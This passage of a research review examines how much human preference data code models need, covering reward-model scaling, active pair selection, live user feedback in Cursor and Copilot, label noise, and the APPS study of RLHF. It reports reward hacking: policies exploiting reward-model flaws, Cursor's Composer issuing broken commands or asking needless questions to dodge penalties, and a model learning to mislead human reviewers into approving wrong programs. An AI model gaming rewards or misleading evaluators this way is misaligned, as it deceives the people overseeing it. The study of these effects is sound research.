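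For code, the full protocol had annotators tell a language model to run the program and check whether it was correct. Liu and colleagues count the result as a human label because a person made the final decision, but much of its information came from running the program. In the smaller HelpSteer3-Preference dataset, programmers also weighed style, and a reward model trained only on their code comparisons was poor at recognizing correct programs. This is consistent with the idea that the instructions to labellers matter as much as their number, although the projects also differed in scale and many other ways.

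There is little evidence that the larger dataset helps with code. JudgeBench, a benchmark of difficult answer pairs, includes 42 pairs of programs from LiveCodeBench, each with one correct and one incorrect program. The best reward model trained on the 26 million pairs chose correctly in 33 of them (78.6%). A version that also used the rejected pairs, with their labels reversed, chose correctly in 36. The standard error is about 6 percentage points, so the difference of three pairs could easily be chance. The smallest model in the series, trained on the same data, got 25 right, which is not clearly better than guessing. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini, at its highest setting, got all 42 right.

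### Why policies gain less than reward models

A better reward model is useful only if it leads to better answers. Hou and colleagues come closest to testing this for code. They trained more than 20 models, with policies of 9, 32 and 200 billion parameters. About 40% of the reward model's data was general chat, 30% mathematics and 30% code. People generally supplied the preference labels, but the code and mathematics data had correct/incorrect labels, so the results for code depend mainly on these and provide little evidence about programmers' preferences.

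The starting 9-billion-parameter model scored 21.0% on LiveCodeBench, which checks programs for correctness with hidden tests. The researchers trained it with two algorithms, two sizes of reward model, and either 4 or 16 sampled answers per prompt.

| Answers per prompt | Reward model | After PPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9B | 24.0% | 21.0% |
| 4 | 32B | 24.3% | 24.3% |
| 16 | 9B | 24.3% | 22.8% |
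| 16 | 32B | 25.0% | 24.5% |

The often-cited failure of GRPO is one cell of this table. Seven of the eight runs improved, and the average gain was 2.8 points. All eight share the same starting score and test problems, so their results aren't independent, but a real gain of a few points is the most likely explanation. The larger reward model added about 1.5 points on average, and sampling four times as many answers added about 0.8.

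On average, training still gained much less than best-of-N selection with the same reward models. Shen, Liu and colleagues at ByteDance (2025) report a similar gap in *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Their RLHF policy did only about as well as sampling five answers from the starting model and keeping the one the reward model ranked highest.

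Some of the gap is inherent in the comparison, because best-of-N gets many attempts at each test problem and a trained policy gets one. If a model solves a problem one time in ten, 64 attempts will almost certainly include a working program, and the reward model only has to find it. The trained policy has never seen the problem, so it has to apply what it learned from successes on other problems. Some successes are also due to luck, which training can't reproduce.

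The reward model's mistakes also have more influence in training. Hou and colleagues sampled several answers to each prompt, subtracted the group's average score from each, and divided by the group's standard deviation. Four programs that score 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0 would get adjusted rewards of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Four working programs that score 0.90, 0.91, 0.92 and 0.93 would get exactly the same rewards. Tiny, possibly meaningless differences between working programs therefore affect the policy as much as large differences between good and bad ones. As the policy improves and more groups consist entirely of working programs, more of its training comes from these tiny differences.

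The policy also changes during training while the reward model stays fixed, so the policy's later answers are less like those the reward model learned from. Meta tried to solve this problem with weekly batches. In Hou and colleagues' experiments, the reward kept rising as they trained on a pool of more than 200,000 prompts, but scores on LiveCodeBench and the mathematics benchmark rose quickly at first and then barely moved. This contradicts Meta's assumption that, "other things being equal", a more accurate reward model directly improves the policy, or at least shows that this condition rarely holds.

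Larger policies gained less from the same 32-billion-parameter reward model. The average gain on mathematics, science and code fell from 4.4 points for the 9-billion-parameter policy to 1.9 for the 200-billion-parameter policy. A stronger policy makes fewer mistakes, and those that remain are probably harder for the reward model to recognize. The number of comparisons that improves a small code model may therefore be too small for a larger one.

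The type of label also mattered. The larger reward model helped with mathematics and code, where its labels recorded correctness. On AlignBench, a test of general preferences, the smaller reward model trained the better policy. Hou and colleagues suggest that the larger one had learned the noise in people's preferences. Liu and colleagues cite a separate study in which reward models kept improving with more data on objective preferences but not on subjective ones. If this holds for programs, extra judgments of whether code works should keep helping long after extra judgments of its style have stopped.

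None of these experiments varied the amount of code feedback. Hou and colleagues varied the size of the reward model's training set, but only for mathematics, with up to 11,000 problems and 40 solutions to each. They measured best-of-N selection and did not train a policy.

Scores on reward model benchmarks are not a safe substitute for testing the policy. When Liu and colleagues compared 31 open reward models, those scoring above 90 on RewardBench were not consistently better on seven newer benchmarks than those scoring around 80. Buying more comparisons may therefore raise a benchmark score without improving much else.

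### When more prompts lowered performance

Once a developer has a reward model, they can expand training without buying more labels by giving the policy more prompts to answer. Shen, Liu and colleagues added 5 million prompts to an original set of 1 million and trained a policy with about 25 billion parameters. Its overall test score was 37.7, the same as with the original million prompts, and its coding score rose from 50.9 to 51.6.

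The researchers attribute this to the policy learning to exploit the reward model. For most tasks, that model compared the policy's answer with a reference answer, and a score above 0.5 meant the policy's answer was better. Answers to about 90% of the new prompts scored above 0.5. But when the researchers read the answers, they found that many were worse than the references. These answers contained patterns that raised the score without improving the content, and the worst of them had the highest scores.

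They then kept only the 10% of new prompts with the lowest scores, on the reasoning that these were harder and less open to exploitation. They also changed the order of training, starting with coding prompts, then adding mathematics, and finally everything else. The coding scores rose in all four comparisons with a model trained on the original prompts:

| Policy | Test set | Original prompts | Selected prompts, code first |
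|---|---|---|---|
| About 25B | Version 1 | 50.9 | 53.3 |
| About 25B | Version 2 (harder) | 41.2 | 42.3 |
| About 150B | Version 1 | 55.5 | 58.7 |
| About 150B | Version 2 (harder) | 48.5 | 50.7 |

The results on the harder test set are more trustworthy because the researchers used version 1 to choose which checkpoint to keep from each training run. In a separate human evaluation of the larger models, the coding score rose from 67.2 to 71.0, but this increase could be due to chance (p = 0.12).

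The policy's overall performance fell when the researchers raised the selected share of new prompts from 10% to 20% or 50%. This doesn't isolate the effect of quantity, because a larger share necessarily included prompts with higher scores, which were the most open to exploitation. A set of 2.5 million prompts as hard as the first 500,000 might have helped.

Code was more resistant to this problem because its reward came from running the programs. Test scores on tasks with such automatic checks kept improving throughout training. When the reward came from a model that compared answers with known correct ones, scores rose until about step 2,800. When the only reference was an answer chosen by a reward model trained on human preferences, scores began to fall after about step 2,100.

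## Choosing what to label while the model is training

A preference dataset usually contains comparisons of whatever answers a model happened to produce. Many of those labels add little, because the two answers hardly differ or because the reward model could already predict the result. A developer might need fewer labels by picking pairs according to what the reward model has yet to learn. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) reports that fewer than 20,000 labels chosen during training worked as well as 200,000 collected beforehand. In this Google DeepMind experiment, a model supplied the labels, and the outcome measured was that same model's approval.

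### How the method picks a pair

The policy was a 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma, Google's open language model. It answered 200,000 prompts on coding, mathematics, writing and other subjects, in batches of 64. It wrote sixteen answers to each prompt, which make 120 pairs, and the method selected one pair to be labeled. A much larger reward model, based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback, supplied the labels. It drew each label at random, using probabilities from the Bradley–Terry formula, so it sometimes labeled the worse answer as better, as people do.

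To choose the pair, Asghari and colleagues added 100 alternative estimates to the policy's reward model. Each estimate adds the output of two small networks to a shared score. One network has random weights that never change, and the other learns from the labels. The random networks make the estimates disagree at first. As labels arrive, the trainable networks learn to cancel this disagreement on answers like those labelled, but it persists on unfamiliar ones. The method selects for labelling the pair on which the 100 predicted probabilities vary most.

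A pair can be close without being disputed. If all 100 estimates put each answer's chance of winning at 50%, the variance is zero and the method skips the pair. If half the estimates put the first answer's chance at 10% and half put it at 90%, the average is still 50%, but a label would show which half is wrong. For a prompt about whether a comment was positive or negative, the least disputed pair of answers was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most disputed was "positive" and "Neutral." The code equivalent of the first pair would be two programs that differ only in their variable names.

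### Online updating and the choice of pair

Asghari and colleagues compared four procedures:

| Procedure | Answers compared | When the policy changes |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | Random pair from the starting policy | After all the labels are in |
| Periodic | Random pair from the latest policy | Every 25,600 labels, retrained from the start |
| Online | Random pair from the current policy's sixteen answers | Every 64 labels |
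| Information-directed | Most disputed pair from the same sixteen | Every 64 labels |

The periodic procedure resembles Anthropic's weekly rounds. The online and information-directed procedures differ almost only in how they choose pairs, so comparing them isolates the effect of that choice. The information-directed reward model also has a slightly larger final stage, but a larger one did not help the other procedures.

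Comparing offline with online training isolates the effect of timing less clearly, because several other things change too. The online procedure also trains the policy on the answers with the highest and lowest estimated rewards, and it adds an "affirmative nudge". Ordinarily, an answer with a 70% chance of beating its rival gets a training signal of 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2, and the rival gets −0.2. A nudge of, say, 0.05 changes these to 0.25 and −0.15, so training raises the probability of good answers more than it lowers that of bad ones. Without the nudge, the policy improved for a while and then collapsed. Stopping early or slowing the training down prevented the collapse but gave worse results than the nudge.

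Asghari and colleagues conclude that online updating and choosing which pairs to label each save a great deal of data. But their tenfold figure is for both together, and they don't say how many labels online updating would need by itself.

With human labellers, the method would involve a lot of waiting, because the policy can't start a new batch until the previous one is labelled. The first 20,000 labels come in 313 batches. If 64 programmers worked in parallel and each comparison took half an hour, collecting those labels would take about 156 hours, or four working weeks.

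### One million labels against one billion

The researchers also project that their method would need only one million labels to match offline training on one billion. They fitted each procedure's results with the curve

w(n) = 1 − 0.5 × (n/a)^(−b)

where w(n) is the win rate against the starting policy after n labels. The constant a is the number of labels at which the curve crosses 50%, and b sets how fast the win rate then approaches 100%.

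Suppose that N offline labels give the same win rate as n labels chosen by the new method. Setting the two curves equal gives

N = a₁ × (n/a₂)^(b₂/b₁)

where the subscript 1 stands for offline training and 2 for the new method. The saving, N/n, is therefore proportional to n^(b₂/b₁ − 1). If the two exponents were equal, the saving would be the same at every scale. It grows only because the new method's curve has the larger exponent.

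The headline figures show how much larger. Going from 20,000 to one million chosen labels is a 50-fold increase. Over the same range, the matching number of offline labels goes from 200,000 to one billion, a 5,000-fold increase. The ratio of the exponents is then

b₂/b₁ = ln 5,000 / ln 50 ≈ 2.2

The projection is very sensitive to this ratio. If the saving is tenfold at 20,000 labels, the saving at one million would be:

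| Ratio of exponents | Saving at one million labels |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 10 times |
| 1.5 | 71 times |
| 2.0 | 500 times |
| 2.18 | 1,000 times |
| 2.4 | 2,400 times |

The experiment had only 200,000 training prompts, with one label each, so the projection extends the offline curve to 5,000 times that many labels. It also assumes that both procedures would eventually win every comparison. If the new method levelled off at a lower win rate, the saving would stop growing and then shrink.

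A thousandfold reduction in labels could also correspond to a modest difference in quality, because offline training improves so slowly as labels are added. If the offline exponent is 0.1 and the win rate is 70%, one more percentage point would take 40% more labels, and a thousand times as many labels would raise the win rate only to 85%. The square-root-log law is similarly flat, with 5,000 times as many comparisons increasing the gain in gold reward by about 30%. Small errors in the measured win rates can therefore produce large errors in the estimated reduction.

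The tenfold saving doesn't depend on this extrapolation, but it was measured using simulated approval. The same model supplied the labels and judged the win rates on 1,000 new prompts, so the experiment could not detect whether a policy had learned to exploit that model's mistakes. Asghari and colleagues report no separate result for coding prompts and ran no hidden tests.

### When random pairs do as well

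A month later, *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reported that choosing which pairs to label brought almost no benefit over picking them at random. The researchers used DPO to train four open models, with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, on answers each model generated during training. Each run used 10,000 examples from Anthropic's chat data or UltraFeedback and was repeated three times. Reward models or GPT-5 models supplied the labels and judged the results, so the study again measured simulated approval.

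| Judge | Policy | Task | Win rate, random pairs | Win rate, chosen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Qwen2.5 7B | General instructions | 54.7% | 49.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | Qwen2.5 7B | General instructions | 58.1% | 51.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | Llama 3.2 3B | Harmlessness | 85.5% | 78.5% |
| GPT-5 mini | Qwen3 1.7B | Harmlessness | 85.1% | 66.4% |
| Skywork reward model | Qwen3 1.7B | Harmlessness | 60.9% | 61.5% |
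| Beaver reward model | Gemma 2B | Harmlessness | 54.9% | 75.9% |

Random pairs gave a higher win rate than chosen pairs in all six comparisons with a GPT-5 judge, by 3 to 19 points. With the other judges, random pairs did better in some comparisons and chosen pairs in others. The 21-point lead for chosen pairs in the last row is unreliable because win rates there had a standard deviation of about 20 points between repeats.

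A high win rate sometimes hid poor answers. In one run, the policy's answers kept getting shorter until all sixteen that the researchers sampled were empty, yet its win rate was above 70%. Choosing pairs seemed to prevent some failures of this kind. With the Beaver judge, training on random pairs lowered Gemma 2B's average score on seven general benchmarks by 9.6 points, while training on chosen pairs left it unchanged.

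Oh and colleagues' random pairs also came from the current policy, so their result conflicts with Google DeepMind's less than it appears to. Their experiment corresponds to the step from online to information-directed training and doesn't test the benefit of online updating.

The two methods also choose different pairs. Oh and colleagues' method first selects the prompts on which the policy's answers are least predictable. It then picks the pairs with the largest difference in DPO's implied reward, which are the pairs on which the policy already has the strongest preference. DPO weights each pair's update by 1 − p, where p is the probability the policy already assigns to the label. A tie has a weight of 0.5, but a pair with a reward difference of 3 has a weight of only 0.05 if the label confirms the preference. Many of the chosen pairs may therefore have changed the policy little. At the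 start of training, every difference is zero, so this step can't distinguish between pairs.

Using DPO may matter too. Asghari and colleagues tried online training without a separate reward model and found it uncompetitive. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) found that the best pairs for training a reward model were not always the best for DPO. They collected answers from 30 open models, had a language model label the selected pairs, and used the labeled pairs for both reward model training and DPO. The table shows gains in percentage points over the same starting model.

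| How pairs were chosen | Average of four benchmarks after DPO | Reward model benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| At random | +4.6 | +27.8 |
| Greatest uncertainty | +1.6 | +29.7 |
| Largest plausible quality gap | +12.0 | +33.9 |

Choosing the most uncertain pairs worked worse than choosing at random for DPO, but at least as well for the reward model. Pairs with a large quality gap worked well for both. DPO gave better results with 5,000 to 10,000 of these pairs than with 60,000 random ones, while the reward model needed about 40,000 to match the full dataset. The advantage may depend on how varied the answers are, since 30 models of different sizes produce much larger gaps than one policy does. None of the four benchmarks tested code, and about half of the total gain from large-gap pairs was on one that measures approval.

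*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) argues for the opposite choice, labelling near-ties. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a label's information about the difference between two scores is p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the first answer wins. This is 0.25 for a tie and about 0.05 for a pair with a 95% favourite, so a near-tie gives about five times as much information. But that information may do little to make code more reliable. Two working programs with different styles can be nearly tied, and estimating more precisely which one people prefer would not help the policy avoid bugs.

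Oh and colleagues also object to the time it takes to choose pairs, which lengthened each training cycle from 9 seconds to 181. This is a strong objection when labels come cheaply from a model, but the extra time hardly matters when people supply them. Even at $10 an hour for the processor, the additional 172 seconds cost about 48 cents, while one of Chen and colleagues' annotations cost $23.

### Choosing pairs before any labels arrive

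A developer can also choose all the pairs in advance, which avoids the wait between batches. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, derived a rule for doing this with DPO. They proved that, with enough labels and under several simplifying assumptions, the policy's shortfall from the best possible one is roughly proportional to

(1/n) × the sum over directions of (importance / information)

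where n is the number of labels. A direction is one way in which the model's parameters could change. Its importance is how strongly that change affects the policy's answers, and its information is how much the chosen comparisons reveal about it. (The exact expression is the trace of a product of two matrices, of which this sum is a simplified case.)

Suppose two directions have importances of 4 and 1. Splitting the labels evenly gives 4/0.5 + 1/0.5 = 10. Giving two-thirds of them to the first direction gives 4/(2/3) + 1/(1/3) = 9, so the same result takes 10% fewer labels, whatever the value of n. The theory therefore supports a constant percentage saving from better pairs, but the projection to a billion labels requires a growing one. The two could be compatible, because the theory covers only pairs chosen before training begins.

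In simulations that matched the theory, the rule reduced the shortfall by 4–44% compared with one existing selection method and by 58–61% compared with another. The shortfall is inversely proportional to the number of labels, so the first method would need up to 1.8 times as many labels to match the rule, and the second about 2.5 times as many.

Han and colleagues also tested the rule on Anthropic's human-labeled chat comparisons. They selected 80,400 or 96,480 of the 160,800 pairs and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on them. GPT-4.1 chose this model's answers more often than those of a model trained on the same number of arbitrary pairs. The rule also helped in a test with only 175 comparisons of film reviews, in which a sentiment classifier took the place of people. Neither test included code or showed how many labels the rule saves.

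### A limit for judgments of correctness

Choosing pairs more carefully could help with code, because only a mixed pair, with one working program and one broken one, gives information about correctness. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, a random pair is mixed with probability 2p(1 − p), while sixteen attempts contain at least one mixed pair with probability 1 − p^16 − (1 − p)^16.

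| Success rate per attempt | Random pair is mixed | Sixteen attempts include a mixed pair | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 15% | 7.5 |
| 10% | 18% | 81% | 4.5 |
| 50% | 50% | Nearly 100% | 2.0 |
| 90% | 18% | 81% | 4.5 |

Even a reward model that found a mixed pair (one working program and one failing program) whenever one existed would multiply the number of informative comparisons by at most eight. The gain is smallest for tasks the model solves half the time. On a task with a 1% success rate, all sixteen programs usually fail, so no pair chosen from them can give the policy a working example.

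Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, proved that some earlier online methods can get stuck in a similar way. In their example, one answer is good and two are equally bad. The method's estimate of how the bad answers compare with the good one is uncertain, so it tries the bad answers more often. But it draws both answers in each comparison from the same policy, so it mostly compares the bad answers with each other, which gives no information about the good one. With realistic settings, this can last for thousands of comparisons. Li and Yan instead compare an answer from the current policy with one from the previous version. Asghari and colleagues' method avoids this mismatch by measuring uncertainty about the comparison it requests, but it still can't request a comparison with an answer the policy never generates.

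### Live feedback in coding products

Users of a coding product react to its current model all day, so the company can collect feedback without paying labellers or waiting for them. The AI company Cursor uses these reactions to train Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) reports that Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and that deploying a new version and collecting data for the next training step takes 1.5 to 2 hours. At that rate, Tab handles 25 to 33 million requests per training step, although many don't lead to a visible suggestion.

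In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model does best by making a suggestion only when p is above 25%. Cursor's actual reward also takes the size of the suggestion into account.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so the number of accepted suggestions barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). If users had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions before, they would now accept about 30 of 79. Most of the improvement could therefore have come from withholding suggestions that users would have rejected, rather than from writing better code.

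GitHub reports a similar pattern for the model behind Copilot's next-edit suggestions, but it did not use users' reactions as the training reward. It first fine-tuned the model on recorded editing sessions from internal volunteers, and found that a smaller set of good recordings worked better than a larger, less carefully selected one. It then used reinforcement learning, with a large reasoning model grading the suggestions. Each row below compares a new release with the one it replaced, and the last column shows the product of the two changes.

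| Release | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Implied accepted suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab | −21% | +28% | +1% |
| GitHub, April 2025 | +17.9% | +10.0% | +30% |
| GitHub, May 2025 | −18.8% | +23.2% | 0% |
| GitHub, November 2025 | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4% |

Copilot's separate completion model also improved. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports that acceptance rose by 12% and the number of characters that users accepted and kept rose by 20%. The new model also responded faster, which may account for some of the increase. GitHub trained the model with a reward that covered quality, relevance and helpfulness, and describes acceptance as a way of evaluating the model. An earlier focus on acceptance could favour many short, simple suggestions.

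Cursor has since extended live training to Composer, its coding agent, which can edit files and run commands. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours that uses billions of tokens from users' sessions. In a controlled comparison with real users, Composer's edits remained in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. Responses were also 10.3% faster, which may explain part of the improvement.

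Such small changes are easy to measure in a popular product. If 80% of edits had remained before and the increase was relative, about 7,300 edits in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting it. Training on these reactions takes far more data because the signal is noisy and needs large batches, as Jackson and colleagues explain. Cursor does not say how many reactions it used, and it reports no change in the share of programs that pass hidden tests.

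Composer also learned to avoid bad ratings. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid command, so the model learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it got no penalty for code it didn't write. Cursor fixed both problems by changing how it calculated the reward. Tab's simplified reward also encourages the model to hold back, since showing nothing scores better than a suggestion with a 20% chance of acceptance. That is useful in autocomplete, but it can lead an agent to avoid difficult work.

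### Acceptance, survival and correctness

*Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (2022), a study of GitHub Copilot, points out that a flawed suggestion can still be a useful starting point. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) found that accepted and rejected suggestions differed in their timing, the developer's habits and the project. A model trained on acceptance can learn these patterns without learning which programs work.

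*When to Show a Suggestion?* (2023) shows how using acceptance as the label could affect the code. The study trained a model on data from 535 programmers to predict whether a programmer would accept a suggestion. Given one accepted and one rejected suggestion, the model would rank the accepted one higher about 70% of the time. But when the study used it to choose among suggestions of different lengths, it often ranked the first few lines of a solution above a more complete version. If users really do accept the partial versions more often, more data of the same kind would not correct this.

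In a classroom experiment reported in *To Tab or Not to Tab*, Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave 55 programming students a tool that sometimes made deliberately wrong suggestions. Students who accepted more suggestions with the Tab key also accepted more of the wrong ones, with a correlation of 0.73, partly because a student who accepts everything also accepts every mistake. The correlation between accepting suggestions and passing tests was −0.10, which is indistinguishable from zero with 55 students. The result may not apply to experienced programmers, but it shows that people can accept faulty code often enough to make acceptance a poor label for correctness.

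Checking what users do with a suggestion after accepting it removes some of the noise. For Ansible Lightspeed, a tool that writes configuration code, *Insights from the Usage of the Ansible Lightspeed Code Completion Service* (2024) counted a suggestion as accepted only if the user kept it and changed less than half of it. Users accepted 49.1% of suggestions by this stricter measure, though these can still include bugs the users didn't notice.

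How long code survives is also an unreliable sign of its quality. In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) followed 648,959 lines of code from people and AI agents after projects had accepted them. Bug fixes made up 35.6% of the later commits that modified the agents' code and 32.5% of those that modified human code. Most of the other commits added features, improved the code or adapted it to changes elsewhere. Treating every modified line as a mistake would therefore mislabel much sound code. A faulty line can also survive for months if nobody runs it.

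Even the comparison between agents' code and human code depends on the method. In November, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, analysed lines from the same projects in 88 ways. When they treated every line as independent, 15 of 22 analyses of the autonomous agent Devin showed its code changing sooner than human code. Only 3 did when they allowed for lines in the same project often changing together. They also discuss a study by Xia and Miller, in which agents' code lasted about as long as human code but needed more bug fixes. The difference in bug fixes depended on how the analysis classified the purpose of each change.

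## Errors in human judgments of code

Users who accept a suggestion usually aren't trying to judge whether it is correct, but even programmers who set out to check a program make mistakes. Some mistakes are random, such as slips of attention, and average out as a developer collects more labels. Others are systematic, such as when most reviewers overlook the same bug, and collecting more labels doesn't correct them because they recur in every new batch.

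### The cost of random mistakes

Suppose that every comparison has the same probability p of carrying the wrong label. As with the deliberately reversed labels in Shen, Sharma and Qin's experiment, this moves a preference closer to a tie. Its distance from 50% shrinks to 1 − 2p times what it was, and for a close preference the number of labels needed grows with the inverse square of that distance. Mistakes therefore multiply the number of labels a developer needs by

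1 / (1 − 2p)²

*Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) derives the same factor for training a policy with a version of DPO. It proves an upper limit on how far the policy's reward falls short of the best possible. The limit is proportional to 1/(1 − 2p) and to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons, so keeping it constant as p rises requires n to grow in proportion to 1/(1 − 2p)². The proof assumes that the developer knows p, that p is the same for every comparison, and that the policy has a simple mathematical form that real language models only approximate.

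A developer can estimate p, the probability that a person judges wrongly, from how often two people agree. If their errors are independent, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is A = (1 − p)² + p². Rearranging gives (1 − 2p)² = 2A − 1. Errors therefore multiply the number of labels needed by 1/(1 − 2p)², or 1/(2A − 1). OpenAI's researchers agreed on about 73% of comparisons between summaries. If programmers agree equally often about code, p is about 0.16 and they need about 2.2 times as many labels as people who never err.

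| Wrong labels (p) | Agreement between two labellers | Labels needed, relative to no mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 91% | 1.2 times |
| 16% | 73% | 2.2 times |
| 20% | 68% | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 58% | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 52% | 25 times |

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the error rate of most real annotation between 5% and 20%, while *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (2025) warns that more than 20% of the labels in preference datasets may be wrong. At a 20% error rate, a developer pays for nearly three times as many labels as with no errors, but training can still work.

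The agreement rate is a rough guide to how often workers err, because it doesn't show who made the mistakes. Anthropic's researchers agreed with its hired workers on 63% of chat comparisons. If both groups were equally error-prone, their errors multiply the number of comparisons needed by 3.8. If the researchers were always right, the workers were wrong 37% of the time and the multiplier is about 15. Some disagreement isn't error, since two good programmers can prefer different styles.

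If a developer knows p, the probability that a label is wrong, changing the training formula can remove the bias from wrong labels. Ordinary DPO assigns each comparison a penalty that depends on how strongly the policy disagrees with the label. Chowdhury and colleagues multiply that penalty by 1 − p, subtract p times the penalty for the opposite label, and divide the result by 1 − 2p. Averaged over random mistakes, the new penalty equals the ordinary penalty for the correct label.

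A test of the method used 10,000 comparisons of film reviews, with labels from a sentiment classifier and 40% of them deliberately reversed. On the classifier's scale, reviews from an ordinary DPO policy averaged 0.88, compared with 0.99 for a policy trained on clean labels. The corrected method also reached 0.99. According to the formula, 10,000 labels at this error rate are equivalent to only 400 clean ones, so a few hundred clean labels would probably have been enough for this easy task. The test measured success by the classifier's scores and included no code.

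Another common response to random mistakes is to have three people label each pair and take the majority choice. With p at 0.16, the majority is wrong about 7% of the time, and the factor falls from 2.2 to 1.3. But each pair takes three labels, so the total is about four times as many labels as error-free labellers would need. Labelling new pairs once each is nearly twice as efficient, provided the developer has enough of them.

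### Mistakes that labellers share

These calculations assume that every comparison is equally likely to be mislabeled. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) drops this assumption and estimates a separate error probability for each comparison. It proves that, given enough data, a suitably corrected loss leads to the same model as clean labels would. However, its guarantee that the estimates converge quickly assumes an accurate reward model or policy at the start, which a developer with unreliable labels lacks.

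Random and shared mistakes can differ greatly even when the average error rate is the same. Suppose two groups of labellers are each wrong 16% of the time on average. The first group has the same 16% error rate on every pair. The second is wrong 10% of the time on nine pairs in ten, but 70% of the time on the rest, where the broken program contains a bug that most people miss.

| | Same error rate on every pair | Shared blind spot on a tenth of pairs |
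|---|---|---|
| Agreement between two labellers | 73% | 80% |
| Wrong after one label per pair | 16% | 16% |
| Wrong after a majority of nine | 0.7% | 9% |
| Wrong after a majority of very many | 0% | 10% |

For the group with the blind spot, collecting more labels worsens the results on the difficult pairs, because the majority vote becomes more likely to favor the broken program. Members of this group also agree with each other more often, so a developer who used agreement to measure quality would choose the wrong group. Detecting the problem requires some pairs whose right answer is known independently, for example from thorough tests.

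### Approval and correctness on APPS

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured what can happen when a model trains on a reward with systematic errors. They used APPS, a set of difficult programming problems with an average of 34 tests each. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Coder, an open code model, on reference solutions, then trained it with PPO on 2,165 problems.

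Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged programs that the model wrote before and after PPO training. All had experience with Python, and the researchers had selected them from 20 candidates after a trial round. They had ten minutes per program, could run it on their own inputs, and didn't know which version of the model had written it. A verdict given with full confidence earned $9 if correct and $1 if wrong. The full set of tests showed which programs were correct.

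| Measure | Before PPO | After PPO | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students' approval | | | +14.3 points |
| Correctness | | | Almost none |
| Students' verdicts that were wrong | 31.3% | 45.7% | +14.4 points |
| Wrong programs that students approved | 29.6% | 47.9% | +18.3 points |

After training, the students' verdicts were little better than chance, although a developer who measured only approval would have concluded that the training had worked. If the students' mistakes were random, the label-noise formula would imply a factor of about 7 before training and 135 afterwards. The actual situation is worse because the additional mistakes were mainly approvals of wrong programs, and more verdicts of the same kind would reinforce them.

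Wen and colleagues counted false approvals only on problems that both versions of the model got wrong, so a change in the problems can't explain the rise. The students didn't put in less effort either, since they spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Nine of the ten made more mistakes on the trained model's programs, but with so few students, the result only just reaches statistical significance (p = 0.049).

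The most important objection is that the training used no human judgments. The researchers had too few to train a reward model, so they instead gave each program a reward of 1 if it passed the two simplest tests for its problem and 0 otherwise. They chose this rule after a pilot study in which students wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The experiment therefore shows the effect of training a policy on simulated judgments from hurried reviewers, and doesn't directly test RLHF.

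The stand-in imitated the students' judgments fairly well. Its correlation with them was 0.59, nearly as high as the correlation between two students (0.63) and higher than the one between students' judgments and true correctness (0.49). More importantly, training on the stand-in raised approval by real people. Still, the stand-in leaves about two-thirds of the variation in students' judgments unexplained. A reward model fitted to real judgments might penalize some wrong programs that pass two simple tests, so the size of the effect could differ.

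The rule that stood in for human judges gave the same program the same verdict every time, so it had no random error, and it could score as many programs as the training needed. Training on its labels still produced almost no gain in correctness. When Wen and colleagues used the full set of tests as the reward instead, correctness improved, and false approvals rose much less.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, raise a different objection. They found that the experiment's code truncated about 30–35% of the programming problems and limited answers to 384 tokens. A model that can't read the whole problem has less chance of learning to solve it. Truncation was much more severe in the question-answering experiment. When Chandna and colleagues gave the model and the reward model the full texts and switched to a newer base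 model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed flat in the original.

The critics did not rerun the programming experiment or any of the human evaluations. In a forum version of their critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, they write that they would be "somewhat surprised" if the flaws explained most of the programming result. The original researchers reply there that such cuts are common in popular training software and that many companies can't afford to train on long texts. The model also improved in the run with all the tests, which counts against the objection if that run used the same limits, as seems likely. The direction of the programming result is therefore credible, but an experiment with ten students and a flawed set-up can't establish its size.

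### How long developers take and how often they are right

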